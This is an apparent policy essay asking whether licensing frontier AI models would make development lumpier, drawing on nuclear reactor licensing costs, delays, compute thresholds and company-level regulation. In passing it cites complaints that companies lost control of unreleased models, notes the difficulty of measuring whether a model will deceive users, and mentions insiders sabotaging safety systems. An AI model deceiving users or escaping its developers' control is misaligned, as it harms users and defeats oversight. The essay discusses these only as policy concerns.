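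AI companies can spread the cost of an approval much further than reactor vendors can. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so one approval could cover every copy and every customer. A vendor with a certified reactor design still needs a license, a site and thousands of construction workers for each plant. A fixed licensing cost that is a burden for a single small reactor would matter much less for a model with millions of users.

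It could still affect how often companies release new versions. The reactor calculation earlier showed that a vendor has a reason to group improvements when each review is expensive. Suppose that a year of improvements to an AI model adds $1 billion to the company's annual revenue. The same formula then gives these intervals:

| Cost of each review | Cheapest interval between releases |
|---|---|
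| $5 million | 5 weeks |
| $57 million (average NRC charge for a design certification) | 4 months |
| $500 million (NuScale's application) | 12 months |

The revenue figure is invented, but the example shows that the effect grows with the price of a review. Companies could keep releasing new versions about as often as they do now if a review cost $5 million, but at $500 million they would combine a year of improvements into each release, making it a much bigger step. A license that also covered a model's minor updates would weaken the effect at any price.

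### Delay

Delay made reactors expensive mainly because owners paid interest on unfinished plants and crews stood idle. A finished AI model needs no construction crew, and 30 days of interest on $1 billion at 7 percent a year is only about $6 million. The larger loss comes from obsolescence. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the cost of matching a $1 billion model falls by about $80 million in 30 days and $400 million in six months. A six-month wait would cost about as much as a year's delay to the nearly finished reactor in the earlier example.

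A company would lose less than this if its rivals had to wait too, and more if foreign companies or developers below the licensing threshold could release comparable models in the meantime.

If engineers can prepare the next version while the regulator tests the current one, a 30-day wait delays every version but doesn't change the interval between them. Releases become less frequent, and the steps between them bigger, only if the regulator falls behind or refuses to consider a new version until it has finished with the last.

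The regulator might well fall behind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that for a testing requirement to be effective, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act relies on government testing, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside organizations.

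A shortage of testers makes reviews weaker if the law lets a company release its model after 30 days, whether or not testing is finished. If the company must wait for approval, the shortage makes reviews longer instead, as happened with reactor operating licenses in the 1970s. Congress could set a deadline, but it would then have to decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval.

### Rules that change and models that change

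Changing the rules for a reactor under construction was expensive because crews had to tear out finished work. Many AI rules would not require redoing work in this way, because a company can add monitoring, restrict who may use a model or train it to refuse certain requests after the main training run. A rule about which data a company may train on is more like the reactor changes, because complying could mean repeating the run. If such a rule were introduced just as a $1 billion run ended, the developer might lose most of that money.

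A regulator could avoid this by applying the new rule only to runs that had not yet begun. EDF did something similar when it saved design changes for the next series of reactors. The wait would be much shorter than EDF's, since training runs usually last months and reactors take years to build. In an emergency, though, officials might not want to leave a dangerous model alone until its successor was ready.

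Rules can be unstable even without a law. Between June and October 2026, American companies went from a voluntary review to an unpublished framework that outsiders described as licensing. A statute with clear standards might give them more certainty. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that favors independent verification of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" because AI changes faster than legislation.

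State laws could add to the instability. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Their supporters want states to be able to add protections, but developers might then have to pass different tests from several regulators. If each regulator charged for a separate review, each release would cost more, and developers would have more reason to release less often.

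Freezing an approved design would be harder to justify for AI than for reactors, because software needs frequent repairs and users would be exposed while a company waited for permission to fix a security flaw. An AI regulator would face many more small changes than the NRC did at Vogtle, and would need a quick way to separate them from important ones. The EU has partly avoided this problem because European Commission guidelines from July 2025 do not automatically count an update as a new model. They treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

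Yet a model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many models do better with more computing time per answer, and that the software around a model also adds abilities. A license for the weights alone would not cover these improvements, but if the license covered the whole system, the developer might need constant amendments.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot repair or recall those copies. It also loses control of copies if someone steals the weights. Review before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for those a company runs on its own servers, where it can still change the model or shut it down.

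### Smaller runs and hidden models

Regulatory thresholds could push companies towards smaller training runs. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. After critics objected that the bill would cover ordinary models as computing became cheaper, lawmakers added a second condition, that the computing had cost at least $100 million. A company planning to spend $105 million would have had a good reason to spend $99 million instead and avoid the law.

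Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to look for ways to stay just below such limits, partly because computing power can be counted in several defensible ways. For example, a company could include or leave out the computing used to generate artificial training data. If a run fails and has to restart from an earlier point, the company could count the repeated work once or twice. Regulators might have to audit training records to check how the total was calculated, which would add to the cost of compliance without making anyone safer.

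Smaller training runs would reduce one kind of lumpiness, but they might not produce weaker models. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through problems before answering. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A threshold based on computing power could therefore encourage companies to develop the same abilities in other ways.

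The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the leading companies did not stay below it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models it believed exceeded 10²⁵ operations. The legal duties took effect that August, so most developers had made their decisions before they had to comply. The count is still some evidence that a company competing at the frontier will accept reporting duties rather than settle for a weaker model, but it doesn't show what the company would do if it needed a license.

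Requiring a license to release a model, but not to use it internally, also gives companies a reason to keep models to themselves. A developer could use an unreleased model to write code and design its successor, then seek approval only for a later version. Customers would see one large step instead of the several smaller ones made inside the company. Development would be no lumpier than before, but the public would have less warning of more capable models. Nobody has measured this effect.

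Internal models can also be dangerous. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI 2026). They wanted independent examination before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would provide this and close the gap that a release license leaves, but it would also involve the regulator much earlier, when delays could hold up research.

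The same bill could force development to be smoother. It would let CAISI require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into new models. Such a limit would slow development and, if the regulator could measure capabilities well enough, rule out very large jumps, much as the AEC's 1973 ceiling stopped utilities from ordering ever-larger reactors. Hashim and colleagues say it could also prevent a company from fully automating its AI research.

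### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid the problem of thresholds for models by regulating the companies that build them. A company would come under the rules if, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. The regulator would then look at how it manages risk across all its work, including how it protects its research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, because financial products change too quickly for rules about each one. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

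This approach removes most of the reasons for lumpier steps. A company would not need a new approval for each version, so it could release improvements as they were ready. It also could not avoid regulation by splitting one large run into smaller ones, because the regulator would count its total spending. But the company would bear a fixed annual cost, which would be hardest to bear for companies just above the spending threshold, so company regulation could still reduce the number of developers.

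A spending threshold could also miss dangerous models built by small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that new methods may let developers reach high capabilities with much less computing power, which could keep their spending below the threshold. A separate rule could cover models that show clearly dangerous abilities, but the regulator would first have to find them.

Recent American policy mixes the two approaches. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set duties by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). That month the administration was also considering an independent regulator, modeled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, to vet the models themselves with the industry's help (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)).

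In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Auditors who work with a company all year could learn its systems once and then check each new version quickly, which would keep the cost per release low. But the companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, who may therefore hesitate to delay a profitable release.

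### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from nuclear history, but usually from weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. Most concern the early control of atomic energy, international security, or international agencies and agreements, while a smaller and newer group deals with domestic safety regulation. None of the lessons Hatz summarizes is about construction costs, so the idea that licensing would make AI development lumpier rests on a part of nuclear history that this literature has hardly used.

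The works on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic. Some recommend a single regulator with deep technical expertise, clear rules for reporting incidents, and private audits under public supervision. One proposal, "affirmative safety", borrows directly from nuclear regulation and would make developers show that certain risks are below limits set in advance. With a fixed limit, a developer can know when it has done enough, which it could not under the nuclear rule to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. But a developer might not be able to prove that it had met the limit, because AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model will deceive its users. Nuclear engineers can use long records of similar pumps to calculate how likely a pump is to fail.

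Critics of the comparison emphasize that AI is software with many uses, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes much faster than nuclear technology. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. She also reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work she reviewed, warn that nuclear history is a single case.

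That warning applies especially to construction costs. A reactor's cost depends heavily on concrete, site labor and years of coordination, none of which goes into a training run. Companies do build large data centers, but a license for a model would not cover their construction. The comparison is more useful for the effects of approval itself, such as the incentive to group changes and the harm from new rules that arrive late. Those effects do not depend on physical construction, although their size in AI is unknown.

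### Weighing slower progress against the risks

Fear of stagnation is reasonable if licensing would delay useful models and prevent some from ever arriving. During each month of delay, people would go without better software, research tools and medical help that they could have used. A slow regulator could also leave the United States behind countries without similar rules.

Many people who build AI nevertheless want a way to slow it down. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. For them, slower progress would be one purpose of regulation. The signers of the September letter to the Senate, which ARI published, also thought the year's incidents had shown that advanced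 AI poses catastrophic and plausibly existential risks.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the disaster it might prevent. If a review costs $57 million and a 30-day delay costs another $80 million, the total is about $140 million per model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, available from Rep. Trahan's office, counted a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To pay for itself, the review would have to reduce the probability of a $1 billion loss by 14 percentage points. For a $1 trillion loss, a reduction of about 0.014 percentage points would be enough. The calculation leaves out what users lose by waiting, and it assumes that testers can recognize a dangerous model.

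Licensing that slowed development but made its steps larger could improve safety in one way and reduce it in another. A delay of a few months gives testers, companies and governments more time to prepare for a model. But if licensing led companies to replace six small releases with one large one, all three groups would have less experience with the intermediate versions, and a serious flaw might first appear in a much more capable model. Lawmakers could limit that risk by keeping reviews cheap, letting minor updates through quickly and covering internal use, so that companies had less reason to save up their improvements or hide them.
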